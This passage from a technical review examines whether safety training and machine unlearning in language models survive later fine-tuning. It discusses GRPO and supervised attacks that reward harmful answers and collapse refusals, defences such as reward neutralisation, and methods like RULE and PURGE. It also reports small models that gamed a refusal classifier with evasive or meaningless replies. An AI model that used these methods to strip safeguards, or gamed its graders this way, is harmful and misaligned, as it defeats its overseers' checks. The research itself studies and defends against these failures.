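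The evidence that the change began in the last layer is weaker than it looks. Copying the last layer's vector from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal over compliance. But after the last layer, the model does almost nothing except convert that vector into word scores, so copying it would restore most of the preference wherever the change began.

Fine-tuning also raised sharpness, a measure of how strongly small weight changes affect the log-probability of a refusal. It rose 11.2-fold in a feed-forward matrix of the last layer, while the corresponding figure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. Part of this increase is expected, because the gradient of a log-probability tends to be larger for text the model assigns a low probability, and refusals had become improbable. That doesn't explain why the increase was concentrated in the last layers,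 so the idea that the output stage is fragile may still be partly right.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations: similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety data, drift in the model's embeddings, and the idea that safe models occupy a "basin" of weight settings that further training can push them out of. These explanations are compatible.

Defences that act during later training can help if whoever runs that training cooperates. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) tested an adaptive regulariser while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful requests, and the rate of unsafe replies stayed low at four learning rates between 0.0000002 and 0.0002. An adversary would leave the regulariser out. A change that lasts only under such protection also isn't the kind of durable change that the reward term in GPT-2 was meant to produce.

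### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning further training tends to return them to the behaviour they acquired in pretraining.

They treat a model as a method of compressing text. A text to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a text with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Making the training texts more probable is therefore the same as compressing them better. A model of limited size can't compress everything well, and it saves the most bits by fitting its largest data sets.

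Ji and colleagues consider a large set $D_1$, such as the pretraining text, a much smaller set $D_2$, such as the safety examples, and a still smaller set $D_3$ that represents later fine-tuning. As $D_3$ grows, the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$ less well. They prove that, under their assumptions, the loss on $D_2$ grows on the order of $|D_1|/|D_2|$ times as fast as the loss on $D_1$. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the model loses its fit to the safety data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

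The theorem doesn't quite describe fine-tuning, because it concerns a model fitted to all three data sets together. It ignores the order of training, although in practice the fine-tuning data comes last and has the final influence on the weights. It concludes that the fit to both older data sets gets worse, which is weaker than showing a return to pretraining, since the model could lose its safety training quickly while also moving away from its pretrained behaviour. Ji and colleagues name their assumption about how probability is distributed over texts as the main theoretical limitation. Applying the theorem to reward training is harder still, because the model generates its own training texts and there is no fixed data set whose size could go into the ratio.

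Their first experiment tests whether it is easier to train a model back toward an earlier stage than forward toward a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three data sets and saved each model at three stages. They then trained earlier stages on text written by later ones, and later stages on text written by earlier ones. The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Training loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so if the earlier stages wrote more predictable text, the loss would be lower in the backward direction even if that direction were no easier to learn.

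A second experiment comes close to the follow-up that Anand and Getzen left out. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive IMDb reviews, and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. They used a sentiment classifier to measure the share of positive continuations. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews had a higher share before the negative fine-tuning, but their share then fell faster and ended up lower than that of models trained on fewer. The same happened with safe and unsafe conversations.

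This crossing is the most interesting evidence for elasticity, because the one-parameter model can't produce it. If two logits follow the same rule, the one that starts further from the behaviour never overtakes the other. But there is a more ordinary explanation than a pull towards pretraining. Training on 10,000 positive reviews also teaches a model a lot about IMDb reviews in general, which could help it learn faster from negative ones. Training a control group on 10,000 neutral reviews before the negative ones would help separate the two explanations.

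The decline also slowed after its rapid start, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model settling near its pretrained state. Ordinary training slows in the same way. When the loss is the negative log-probability of the behaviour, the gradient on the logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the behaviour's probability, so it shrinks as the behaviour becomes more common.

The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models (tested from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama versions with more pretraining. If the trend continues at larger sizes, the effects of any brief intervention could initially fade even faster. However, all these tests used supervised fine-tuning both to establish the change and to reverse it.

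### When the further training uses a reward

Reward training seems to disturb a model's earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, and there was no KL penalty. With GRPO, scores on six unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly constant as the new skill improved. Supervised models reached similar levels of the new skill but lost much more of their old ability, especially after training on mathematics.

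Shenfeld and colleagues trace the difference to how far each method moves the model's output probabilities. Their toy example uses pictures of handwritten digits, where any even digit counts as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit. Suppose the original model responds to a picture of a 4 with "4" 50% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and "5" 40% of the time. Reward training can eliminate "5" and keep the other two in proportion, which gives a KL divergence from the original of $\log(1/0.6)$, or 0.51. If the supervised label is "8", training the model to always give that answer also makes it always correct, but the divergence is $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30.

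In the toy problem, a curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and a similar curve explained 71% in the language models. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reward training. So the advantage comes from the target distribution, and reward training usually reaches one close to the original model's because it samples from the model being trained.

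The size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well. In the toy problem, it explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change. A model could lose an old skill after a small weight change or forget nothing after a large one. This is another reason to doubt a bonus based only on how far the weights move.

If reward training has suppressed a behaviour, later reward training on an unrelated task should leave the suppression mostly intact. But the original reward training probably moved the model only a short distance, so later supervised fine-tuning might not have to move it far to bring the behaviour back. Both points are inferences from these results, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured the loss of skills, not the return of suppressed behaviours.

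Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, measured harmful replies directly. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct. Their figures include Qwen2.5-7B before instruction tuning, after it, and after subsequent GRPO on mathematics, which is enough to calculate a retained effect.

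| Test (number of prompts) | Base | Instruct | After GRPO | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed harmful requests (1,000) | 26.1% | 14.3% | 17.1% | 0.76 |
| Hate speech (178) | 15.7% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.00 |
| Physical safety (100) | 45% | 27% | 34% | 0.61 |
| Harmful questions (100) | 29% | 14% | 13% | 1.07 |
| Controversial topics (40) | 15% | 10% | 7.5% | 1.50 |

Most of the reduction survived, but the small tests are very noisy, and a retained effect of 1.50 comes from a single reply out of 40. A version trained on programming kept more of the reduction on the largest test, with a retained effect of 0.95. The original reduction reflects everything the developer did between the two releases, not just safety training.

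Cho and colleagues conclude that this kind of training leaves safety intact. Across all their reward-trained models, the rate of harmful replies fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. But that average includes models trained from base versions, which rarely refused harmful requests to begin with. In all three runs that started from instruction-tuned models, harmful replies became more common on the largest test. The worst case was the 32-billion-parameter model, which went from 9.9% to 15.7%.

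Supervised fine-tuning still looks considerably worse. Two published reasoning models fine-tuned from the same 32-billion-parameter version scored 27.5% and 50.3% on that test. Their training data differed from the reward-trained model's, so the training method may not account for the whole gap.

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the resilience. Suppose a model can answer a prompt along several paths $r$, each with its own chance of success $g(r)$. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ is

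$$p^*(r) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(r)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to take two paths. One succeeds 90% of the time and is safe 60% of the time, and the other succeeds 50% of the time and is always safe. The average safety is 80%. Training for success with $\beta = 1$ lowers it to 76%, and training with $\beta = 0.1$ lowers it to 61%, because the model shifts towards the more successful path. If success and safety are unrelated, the shift doesn't change average safety. This resembles the right-angle condition, where the reward doesn't push along the behaviour.

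The guarantee's weakness is that it treats each prompt separately. A program that checks arithmetic gives no reward for replies to harmful requests, so in theory those replies should not change. In a real model, they depend on the same weights as the arithmetic replies, so training on mathematics can change them too. The KL penalty offers little extra protection here, because the 7-billion-parameter run used a $\beta$ of only 0.0001.

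### Reward neutralisation

Further training by reward does much more damage when it rewards harmful answers. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Cao (2025) used GRPO to reward three open models for detailed harmful answers and found that their refusals collapsed, within 50 steps for two of the models. As a defence, Cao proposes reward neutralisation, which trains a model in advance to answer harmful requests with very short refusals that contain no explanation.

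The defence exploits GRPO's dependence on score differences within a group of sampled replies. If every reply is an equally terse refusal, a hostile scorer gives them all the same low score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Cao trained the defence with GRPO too, using 60 to 80 prompts each on biochemical hazards and cybercrime. The reward was highest for bare refusals and lower for any elaboration. The hostile training then ran for 200 steps on 20 new prompts per subject, and a model scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 10.

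| Model | Standard, step 50 | Standard, step 200 | Defended, step 50 | Defended, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 8.9 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 8.4 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The defended models did far better, though Qwen's score was still rising slowly when the test ended. The defence also requires near-perfect ties between scores, because low scores don't neutralise a hostile reward if they differ at all. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 10, about −0.58 for each of the first three replies and 1.73 for the fourth.

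The defence may work mainly because the model almost never samples a harmful reply for the hostile reward to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on supplied texts rather than its own samples, so there is little reason to expect the same protection against it. Cao tested only reward-based attacks.

It is also unclear how well the defended models still worked, because Cao gives no results for ordinary tasks. One reply that Cao prints from late in the hostile training reads "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved", which is harmless but isn't a refusal, so some of the low scores may reflect broken language. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and nobody appears to have replicated it.

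Cao's experiment nevertheless comes closest to following a penalised behaviour through later training, because it used reward training both to make the change and to try to reverse it. In every experiment that used rewards, including Cao's, the reward depended on the sampled replies. None of these studies used a reward term aimed at particular weights, so they provide no direct evidence that such a term would make a change last longer.

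A fair test would have to compare models in which the behaviour is equally improbable before further training, not just equally rare in a few hundred samples. Otherwise, a model trained with the weight term might seem more durable only because its logit started at −10 instead of −6. Measuring the log-probability each model assigns to a fixed set of bitter reviews would reveal such a difference before retraining.

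## Unlearning through a reward

Machine unlearning is meant to remove chosen content, such as a person's private details or the text of a copyrighted book, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The forget set contains examples of the content to remove, and the retain set contains examples of what to keep. The strictest standard, exact unlearning, requires the treated model to be statistically indistinguishable from one trained only on the retain set. Retraining a large model to check this takes too much compute, so researchers mostly test what the treated model writes.

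An output penalty suits such tests. The model answers questions about the unwanted content, and answers that reveal it receive a low reward. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) describes two early versions. Quark (Lu and colleagues, 2022) lowers the reward for undesirable text and uses a KL penalty to preserve the model's style. DeMem (Kassem and colleagues, 2023) rewards the model for moving away from the wording of memorised text while keeping its meaning. This protects against verbatim copying, but the model can still reveal the content in other words.

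Later methods are meant to suppress the content too. Most of their tests use RWKU, a benchmark for making models forget famous people. RWKU scores an answer by its overlap with a reference answer, roughly the share of the reference's words that the answer repeats in the same order. If the reference is "Stephen King", the answer "Stephen Hawking" scores 0.5. A refusal usually scores close to zero, regardless of what information the model retains.

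### Rewarding refusals

*RULE* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2025) treats unlearning as learning when to refuse. To make a model forget the novelist Stephen King, for example, RULE first fine-tunes it to refuse questions about him. Reward training then mixes these questions with boundary questions, which another language model writes by replacing King with someone the model may discuss, such as J. K. Rowling. Each answer can earn two half-points.

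| Question about | First half-point | Second half-point |
|---|---|---|
| King | The answer matches a refusal template | The answer names King |
| Rowling | The answer doesn't match a refusal template | The answer resembles the original model's |

A refusal that names King earns 1. The reward contains no direct check for leaks, so an answer that names him and reveals everything the question asked for earns 0.5, the same as a refusal that omits his name.

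RULE needs less data than the competing methods. Its forget questions contain about 12% as many tokens as their forget set, and its boundary questions about 8% as many as their retain set. Zhang and colleagues tested RULE on Llama 3 8B Instruct with several reward-training algorithms, including the policy-gradient methods GRPO and Reinforce++. They compared it with NPO and its variant SimNPO, which unlearn through a loss function.

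| Version | Overlap on forget questions | Naturalness | Overlap on related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
| NPO with a KL term | 45.4 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 30.5 | 76.5 |
| Refusal fine-tuning only | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| RULE with Reinforce++ | 22.6 | 81.6 | 64.2 |

Lower is better in the first column of scores, and higher is better in the other two. Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 17.5 points in forgetting and 16.3 in naturalness, but the two gains come from different versions of RULE. The Reinforce++ version forgot the most, but its score on questions about related people and works fell by 23 points. The GRPO version gave the most natural answers, and its score on the same questions fell by 14 points.

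The naturalness score partly double-counts forgetting, because it averages automated ratings for readability, truthfulness and helpfulness, and the helpfulness rating falls when a response reveals the information to be forgotten. The original model scored only 26.4 for helpfulness on the forget questions, presumably because it answered them.

The boundary questions were essential. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with questions about an unrelated person, overlap on the forget questions fell to 19.9, but overlap on related questions also dropped sharply, to 23.6, because the model had learned to refuse far too much.

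RULE suppresses knowledge almost by design. To refuse the question "Who wrote *Carrie*?", a model must still connect the book with King. Without that connection, it could guess or answer "I don't know", but it would have no basis for treating this question differently from one about any other novel.

The RWKU forget questions include nine kinds of adversarial prompt, such as role play, extra background about the person and questions in another language. On these, RULE with GRPO scored 38.3, and the original model scored 74.7. Plain NPO did slightly better than RULE, at 35.3, so RULE's advantage came from ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments don't include further training. Resistance to adversarial prompts is no evidence of resistance to fine-tuning, because a prompt changes only the input, while fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the refusal. In the earlier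 fine-tuning experiments, Llama 3.1's refusals mostly disappeared after 100 harmless examples.

### Rewarding the absence of listed words

PURGE, the method that Zaradoukas and colleagues propose, uses GRPO to train a model to avoid terms linked to the people it should forget, without requiring it to refuse. For each person, GPT-4 extracts names, titles and places from the model's own answers about that person, and the researchers check the results and keep 50 terms. An answer's reward is 1 if it contains none of these terms and 0 otherwise.

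Suppose the list includes "Carrie", the question asks for King's first published novel, and the model writes four answers.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| *Carrie* | 0 | −1 |
| His debut was *Carrie*, from 1974 | 0 | −1 |
| *The Sun Also Rises* | 1 | 1 |
| The one about a bullied girl with telekinetic powers | 1 | 1 |

The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and 1. Training makes the last two answers more likely by the same amount, although one is false and the other lets anyone who knows the plot identify the book.

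These four answers are invented, except for *The Sun Also Rises*, a Hemingway novel that the PURGE-trained model did give as King's debut. Other answers reported by Zaradoukas and colleagues show how little a model may need to change. When asked for the singer Marie Osmond's debut single, which is "Paper Roses", the trained model answered "Paper Rosie". When asked for the pen name of the man who wrote *The Stand*, it answered "Stephen King", which is wrong as a pen name but identifies the person it was supposed to forget.

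### What 11% and 98% measure

The abstract reports that PURGE achieves 11% unlearning effectiveness and keeps 98% of the original utility, but the paper doesn't define either figure. The results for Phi-3-Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, suggest what the two figures mean.

| RWKU questions | Original overlap | After PURGE | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 0.483 | 0.428 | 0.296 |
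| Direct questions | 0.523 | 0.422 | 0.257 |
| Adversarial prompts | 0.601 | 0.481 | 0.369 |

The score on fill-in questions fell by 11% of its original value, and scores on the other two types fell by an average of 11 percentage points, so the 11% figure could come from either calculation. Either way, it measures a reduction in matching words, not the share of knowledge that PURGE erased. Averaged over the three types, the trained model kept 83% of the original word overlap.

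The 98% is easier to reconstruct. Scores on four benchmarks, for general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and trivia, add up to 1.839 before PURGE and 1.812 after it, which is 98.5% of the original total. The total doesn't show that general knowledge fell from 0.680 to 0.644 while trivia rose from 0.383 to 0.423.

NPO forgot considerably more than PURGE and kept similar general scores, though it lost more on questions about related people and works. Zaradoukas and colleagues attribute the stronger forgetting to NPO's forget set, which has 22 times as many tokens as PURGE's. But they count only the tokens in the forget sets, and GRPO also has to generate a group of answers to every training question.

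A second benchmark, TOFU, uses invented authors, so researchers can compare a model trained on all of them with one that never saw the authors to be forgotten. TOFU's truth ratio compares the probabilities a model assigns to true and false answers. On this measure, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 0.475 when trained on all the authors and 0.627 when trained without the ones to be forgotten. PURGE raised the first model's score to 0.484, about 6% of the way to the second's.

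PURGE lowered the overlap for eight of RWKU's nine kinds of adversarial prompt. Zaradoukas and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models afterwards, so their results don't show whether the reduction would survive further training.

### What the theorems assume

Zaradoukas and colleagues also offer a proof that PURGE suppresses the listed words. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model uses a forbidden term after $t$ updates, and $p_*$ the same probability for the original model. Their first theorem states that

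$$p_{t+1} \le (1-\alpha)(1-\eta\varepsilon)\,p_t + \alpha\,p_*$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of an update, $\varepsilon$ is the clipping range, and $\alpha$ is the weight that the original model keeps when one mixes it with the updated model. If $\alpha$ is above zero, the theorem guarantees in the long run only that leakage ends no higher than $p_*$, where it began. GRPO doesn't mix in the original model, so $\alpha$ is zero and the bound becomes

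$$p_T \le (1-\eta\varepsilon)^T p_0$$

which does shrink to zero.

The weak point is the factor $1-\eta\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that every update cuts the probability of every forbidden answer to at most $1-\eta\varepsilon$ times its previous value, and the justification given is the zero reward and clipping. But clipping limits how much the objective can gain from a change, which doesn't guarantee a minimum change. When the model leaks so consistently that every sampled answer contains forbidden terms, all the scores tie at 0 and the reward provides no signal for changing the model, so the assumption fails.

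Even if the bound held, it would be loose. With a typical learning rate of 0.000001 and a clipping range of 0.2, the bound would take about 3.5 million updates to halve.

The second theorem concerns usefulness. If $u$ is any score between 0 and 1, its average changes by at most

$$\Delta_u \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\theta'} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta^*})}$$

where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the original model and $\pi_{\theta'}$ the trained one. This is a standard inequality, and the difficulty lies in applying it. Zaradoukas and colleagues insert a divergence of 0.05 from training and obtain a maximum loss of about 0.16. That divergence comes from questions about the person to forget, whereas the theorem needs the divergence on the questions the model should still answer. It also needs the divergence of whole answers, and PURGE's loss estimates it token by token. If 0.05 is an average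 per token, a 20-token answer has a total of 1 and the bound rises to 0.71. For a 100-token answer it exceeds 1 and so rules out nothing.

In a third theorem, Zaradoukas and colleagues claim that PURGE's average loss approaches that of a retrained model, but they say they can't test this. Two models with the same average loss can still store different information.

None of these bounds can show that knowledge was removed from the weights, because $p_t$ is a probability of words in the output. A filter that blocks the 50 terms during generation would bring $p_t$ to zero without changing any weights. Zaradoukas and colleagues leave open whether PURGE erases knowledge or only makes it harder to retrieve.

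### The same forgetting score from different behaviour

The reward heavily influences what a model learns to do instead of leaking. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) compared four rewards on Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They chose ten people for the models to forget, including Confucius and Serena Williams, and trained LoRA matrices with GRPO for each person.

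- The word-list reward is PURGE's, and uses its published lists.
- The anti-refusal reward gives 0.4 for avoiding the listed terms and up to 0.6 more if a classifier judges that the answer isn't a refusal. An answer with a listed term gets nothing.
- The rubric reward uses a language model as a judge and gives full marks to useful information about the broader topic that doesn't help to answer the original question.
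- The refusal reward is the classifier's probability that the answer is a refusal.

Balbastre and colleagues wanted the third kind of behaviour. For example, a model that has forgotten Bruce Lee could still respond to a question about his fighting style with useful information about martial arts.

After training, each model answered 60 new questions about the person it was supposed to forget. A separate language model judged whether each answer leaked information, whether it gave useful information about the broader topic, and whether it refused or avoided the question. The table gives medians across the ten people for the 3-billion-parameter model, which had a supervised warm-up before the reward training.

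| Reward | Change in RWKU forget score | Leaks | Useful broad answers | Refuses or avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | −0.316 | 32.5% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Anti-refusal | −0.217 | 45.0% | 95.0% | 32.5% |
| Rubric | −0.218 | 1.7% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Refusal | −0.261 | 0% | 6.7% | 100% |

The anti-refusal and rubric rewards reduced the benchmark score by almost the same amount, yet one model leaked in 45% of its answers and the other in under 2%. The model trained with the word-list reward had the best benchmark score but still leaked in about a third of its answers, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have picked the wrong model. The questions may explain part of the mismatch, since most RWKU questions have short factual answers, while the new questions tend to lead to longer explanations.

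The last three columns can add up to more than 100% because one answer can fit several descriptions. For example, if a question is about Bruce Lee's own style, an answer about taekwondo is useful on the broader topic but also avoids the question. The rubric model's high rate of avoidance is therefore mostly behavior that its reward encouraged. One such answer earned full marks despite making some doubtful claims about film history.

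The same reward also led to different behaviour in models of different sizes. These are the medians for the word-list reward, again after a warm-up:

| Model size | Leaks | Useful broad answers | Refuses or avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.5% | 5.8% | 98.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.8% | 1.7% | 99.2% |
| 3 billion | 32.5% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| 7 billion | 50.0% | 95.8% | 18.3% |

Refusing to answer is a safe way to avoid 50 terms, and the small models nearly always refused. The largest model kept answering and leaked information in words that weren't on the list. Results from one model size are therefore weak evidence about another, and PURGE's main results come from a single 3.8-billion-parameter model.

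Some models exploited the classifier. One 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with the anti-refusal reward, responded to a question about Karl Marx with several sentences on its obligations as an AI. The response avoided the question entirely, but the classifier didn't count it as a refusal. A 7-billion-parameter model, trained to refuse, responded to a question about Marlon Brando's acting technique with "This method is transformative", which the classifier counted as a refusal.

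The comparison somewhat favours the rubric. The warm-up taught the models to give broad answers, and Balbastre and colleagues stopped it when enough of those answers earned full marks under the rubric. They acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show the rubric would do better from a neutral start. They also ran each combination of person and condition only once.

Their RWKU scores include adversarial prompts, but they didn't test further training, and they state that the results don't rule out relearning. For the 60 new questions, the models always chose the most probable next token. A model that never leaks under that rule may still leak under ordinary sampling.

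### A good answer has to come up first

GRPO can only reinforce an acceptable answer that the model has sampled. If a fraction $q$ of the model's answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, a group of $G$ answers contains both kinds with probability

$$1 - q^G - (1-q)^G$$

and only such groups teach the model anything. If one answer in a thousand is acceptable, a group of eight is informative 0.8% of the time. If one in ten is acceptable, the figure is 57%.

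Without a warm-up, the larger Qwen models almost never produced such groups. Balbastre and colleagues stopped a run if no more than 5% of the groups in its first pass through the data had any variation in reward. With a reward of 0 or 1 and groups of eight, a model reaches that limit when about one answer in 150 is acceptable. Their tables list only one run without a warm-up that passed the limit among the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, and the resulting model still leaked in 98% of its answers.

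At every size, the original model's most probable answer leaked on nearly every question. The smaller models' sampled answers seem to have varied more, perhaps because those models had learned less about the people, so some samples missed the listed terms by accident. The larger models kept giving the correct answer. Increasing the group size to 16 and then 32 didn't help in trial runs with the word-list reward. At 32, the same 5% limit corresponds to roughly one acceptable answer in 600, so acceptable answers may have been rarer than that.

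The refusal classifier gives a score between 0 and 1, so it could in principle distinguish between answers that are all unacceptable. But GRPO's normalisation turns even tiny score differences into full-sized advantages, as in the attack on neutralised rewards. Balbastre and colleagues therefore rounded the scores to two decimals, so when all the answers' scores round to zero, the model again has nothing to learn from.

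A short supervised warm-up solved the problem. The models trained on examples of moving to a neighbouring topic until more than a tenth of their sampled answers earned full marks on the rubric. More than half the groups become informative at about that rate. All the larger models then learned from all four rewards. The warm-up alone did little unlearning, since the 7-billion-parameter model still leaked in 97.5% of its answers afterwards.

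RULE also depends on initial training on refusals. Without it, Zhang and colleagues' model had an overlap of 71.4 on the forget questions, close to the original 76.9. Adding an instruction during sampling to forget the person lowered the overlap to 44.2, compared with 27.7 for the full method.

Another option is a finer reward. According to Balbastre and colleagues, Zaradoukas and others found in a 2026 follow-up to PURGE that graded word-based rewards make training converge faster than a reward of 0 or 1. Even if every answer leaks, a graded reward can score an answer with one listed term higher than an answer with five. Training would then need many steps to get from fewer leaks to none, and a model could take those steps by paraphrasing the listed terms.

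The need for a warm-up makes it harder to tell what the reward did to the weights. Supervised training first teaches the model the replacement behaviour, and the reward then makes that behaviour more common. Either stage could therefore be the reason the result does or doesn't survive further training.

### Unlearning an algorithm and inventing it again

*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models could have invented 20 well-known algorithms. It uses models that have unlearned the algorithms, which takes less compute than training a model that has never seen them. If a model still writes a working version of an algorithm after unlearning it, either the unlearning was incomplete or the model worked the algorithm out.

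They used two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, and made a separate unlearned version for each algorithm. They first used supervised training on refusals, because early runs without it earned almost no reward. They then trained with GRPO, where an answer received a reward of 1 if a language-model judge found it readable and found that it revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. A loss on other mathematics and programming examples helped preserve general ability.

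On average, 90% to 96% of the unlearned models' test answers revealed nothing about the algorithm. The models then received a programming problem with a time limit that favoured the missing algorithm. They could run code, and after a failed attempt the same model, acting as a checker, gave feedback. Each version made 128 attempts with no help, 128 with a general hint, and 128 with a step-by-step description. The table shows some results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

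| Algorithm | Purpose | Test answers that revealed nothing | Solved without hints | Solved with step-by-step help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman | Compressing data | 98.3% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | Finding shortest routes | 72.1% | 55.5% | 85.9% |
| Euclid | Finding a common divisor | 100% | 37.5% | 86.7% |
| Prim | Building the cheapest network | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Moore's vote | Finding a majority item | 97.4% | 0% | 100% |
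| Strassen | Multiplying matrices | 100% | 0% | 25.0% |

Without hints, none of the three models ever solved the problems for nine of the 20 algorithms. Zhao, Luo and colleagues conclude that current models have limited ability to invent foundational algorithms. They treat the success rate as an approximate upper limit on that ability, because any knowledge left after unlearning could only raise it.

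The model that had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm may have kept some knowledge of it, since more than a quarter of its test answers still revealed something about the algorithm. Prim's algorithm is a useful comparison because it is built on a very similar idea, and a model that had unlearned one could still draw on the other. The model that had unlearned Prim's algorithm revealed less in its test answers and never found the algorithm again, while the model that had unlearned Dijkstra's succeeded more than half the time. This difference is at most suggestive of leftover knowledge, because the two programming problems may also differ in difficulty.

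The results for Euclid's and Huffman's algorithms are harder to interpret. The test answers were almost clean, yet the models often solved the problems. Euclid's algorithm is short enough that a good programmer might rediscover it. But Zhao, Luo and colleagues used only questions about concepts as unlearning data, leaving out programming tasks so that the models wouldn't learn to refuse them. The reward therefore never acted directly on the models' ability to write the algorithms as code, and that ability may have survived even where the models no longer explained the idea.

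Reading the model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it discovered the algorithm or relied on memory. In one printed attempt, the model tried several slower methods and arrived at something like Dijkstra's algorithm in the eleventh round, after feedback from the checker. That looks like discovery, but remembered fragments could have guided which ideas it tried and kept.

Failure to reproduce an algorithm after unlearning is just as ambiguous, because the model may have lost only an easy way to recall it. In another experiment, Zhao, Luo and colleagues changed no weights and only prevented four models from writing words associated with the algorithm's name. Success rates fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points. All the knowledge was still in the weights, but the models had more trouble using it without the name.

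Unlearning also damaged the model's general abilities somewhat. Gemma's average score on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 82.2% to 68.0%, and the version that had unlearned a method for reversing a text-compression step scored 45.6%. Some failures may therefore reflect weaker reasoning. The damage also undermines the proposed upper limit, because an undamaged model that had never seen the algorithm might do better than the unlearned one.

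The models could still implement most of the algorithms when given step-by-step descriptions, but those descriptions contain too much of the answer to test whether the models remembered the algorithms. A better test would compare how quickly they relearn an algorithm with how quickly a model that had never seen it learns it. Zhao, Luo and colleagues' recovery phase changes only the prompts and feedback, not the weights, so it doesn't test relearning speed or resistance to further training.

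## Unlearning through a loss function

A reward can reinforce only answers that the model samples, so the reward-based methods needed a warm-up. Many unlearning methods instead use a loss computed on unwanted texts that the developer supplies. The training software differentiates this loss directly, so unlearning can start even if the model gives the unwanted answer every time. Researchers have fine-tuned the resulting models to see whether the forgotten content comes back, a test that the reward-based studies left out.

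### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Instead of raising the probability of each text, it lowers the probability of every answer $y$ in the forget set $D_f$ by minimising

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

This loss has no lower limit, because a log-probability can fall indefinitely. Training also pushes hardest on answers the model has already stopped giving, because the gradient on a token's own logit is $1-p$, which is 0.1 when the token has probability 0.9 and 0.99 when it has probability 0.01.

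Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, forgetting improved briefly, then the model's general usefulness dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. A common remedy, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, slows the collapse by changing the loss itself. It takes the DPO loss, which compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, and drops the preferred answer:

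$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_f}\Big[\log\big(1 + \rho^{\beta}\big)\Big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Differentiating this gives the same gradient as gradient ascent, except that each answer's term is multiplied by the weight $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. The weight is 1 at the start, when $\rho = 1$, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, whereas in gradient ascent it stays at 1. For a 20-token answer with $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.20 once every token has fallen to a third of its original probability, and about 0.02 once every token has fallen to a ninth.

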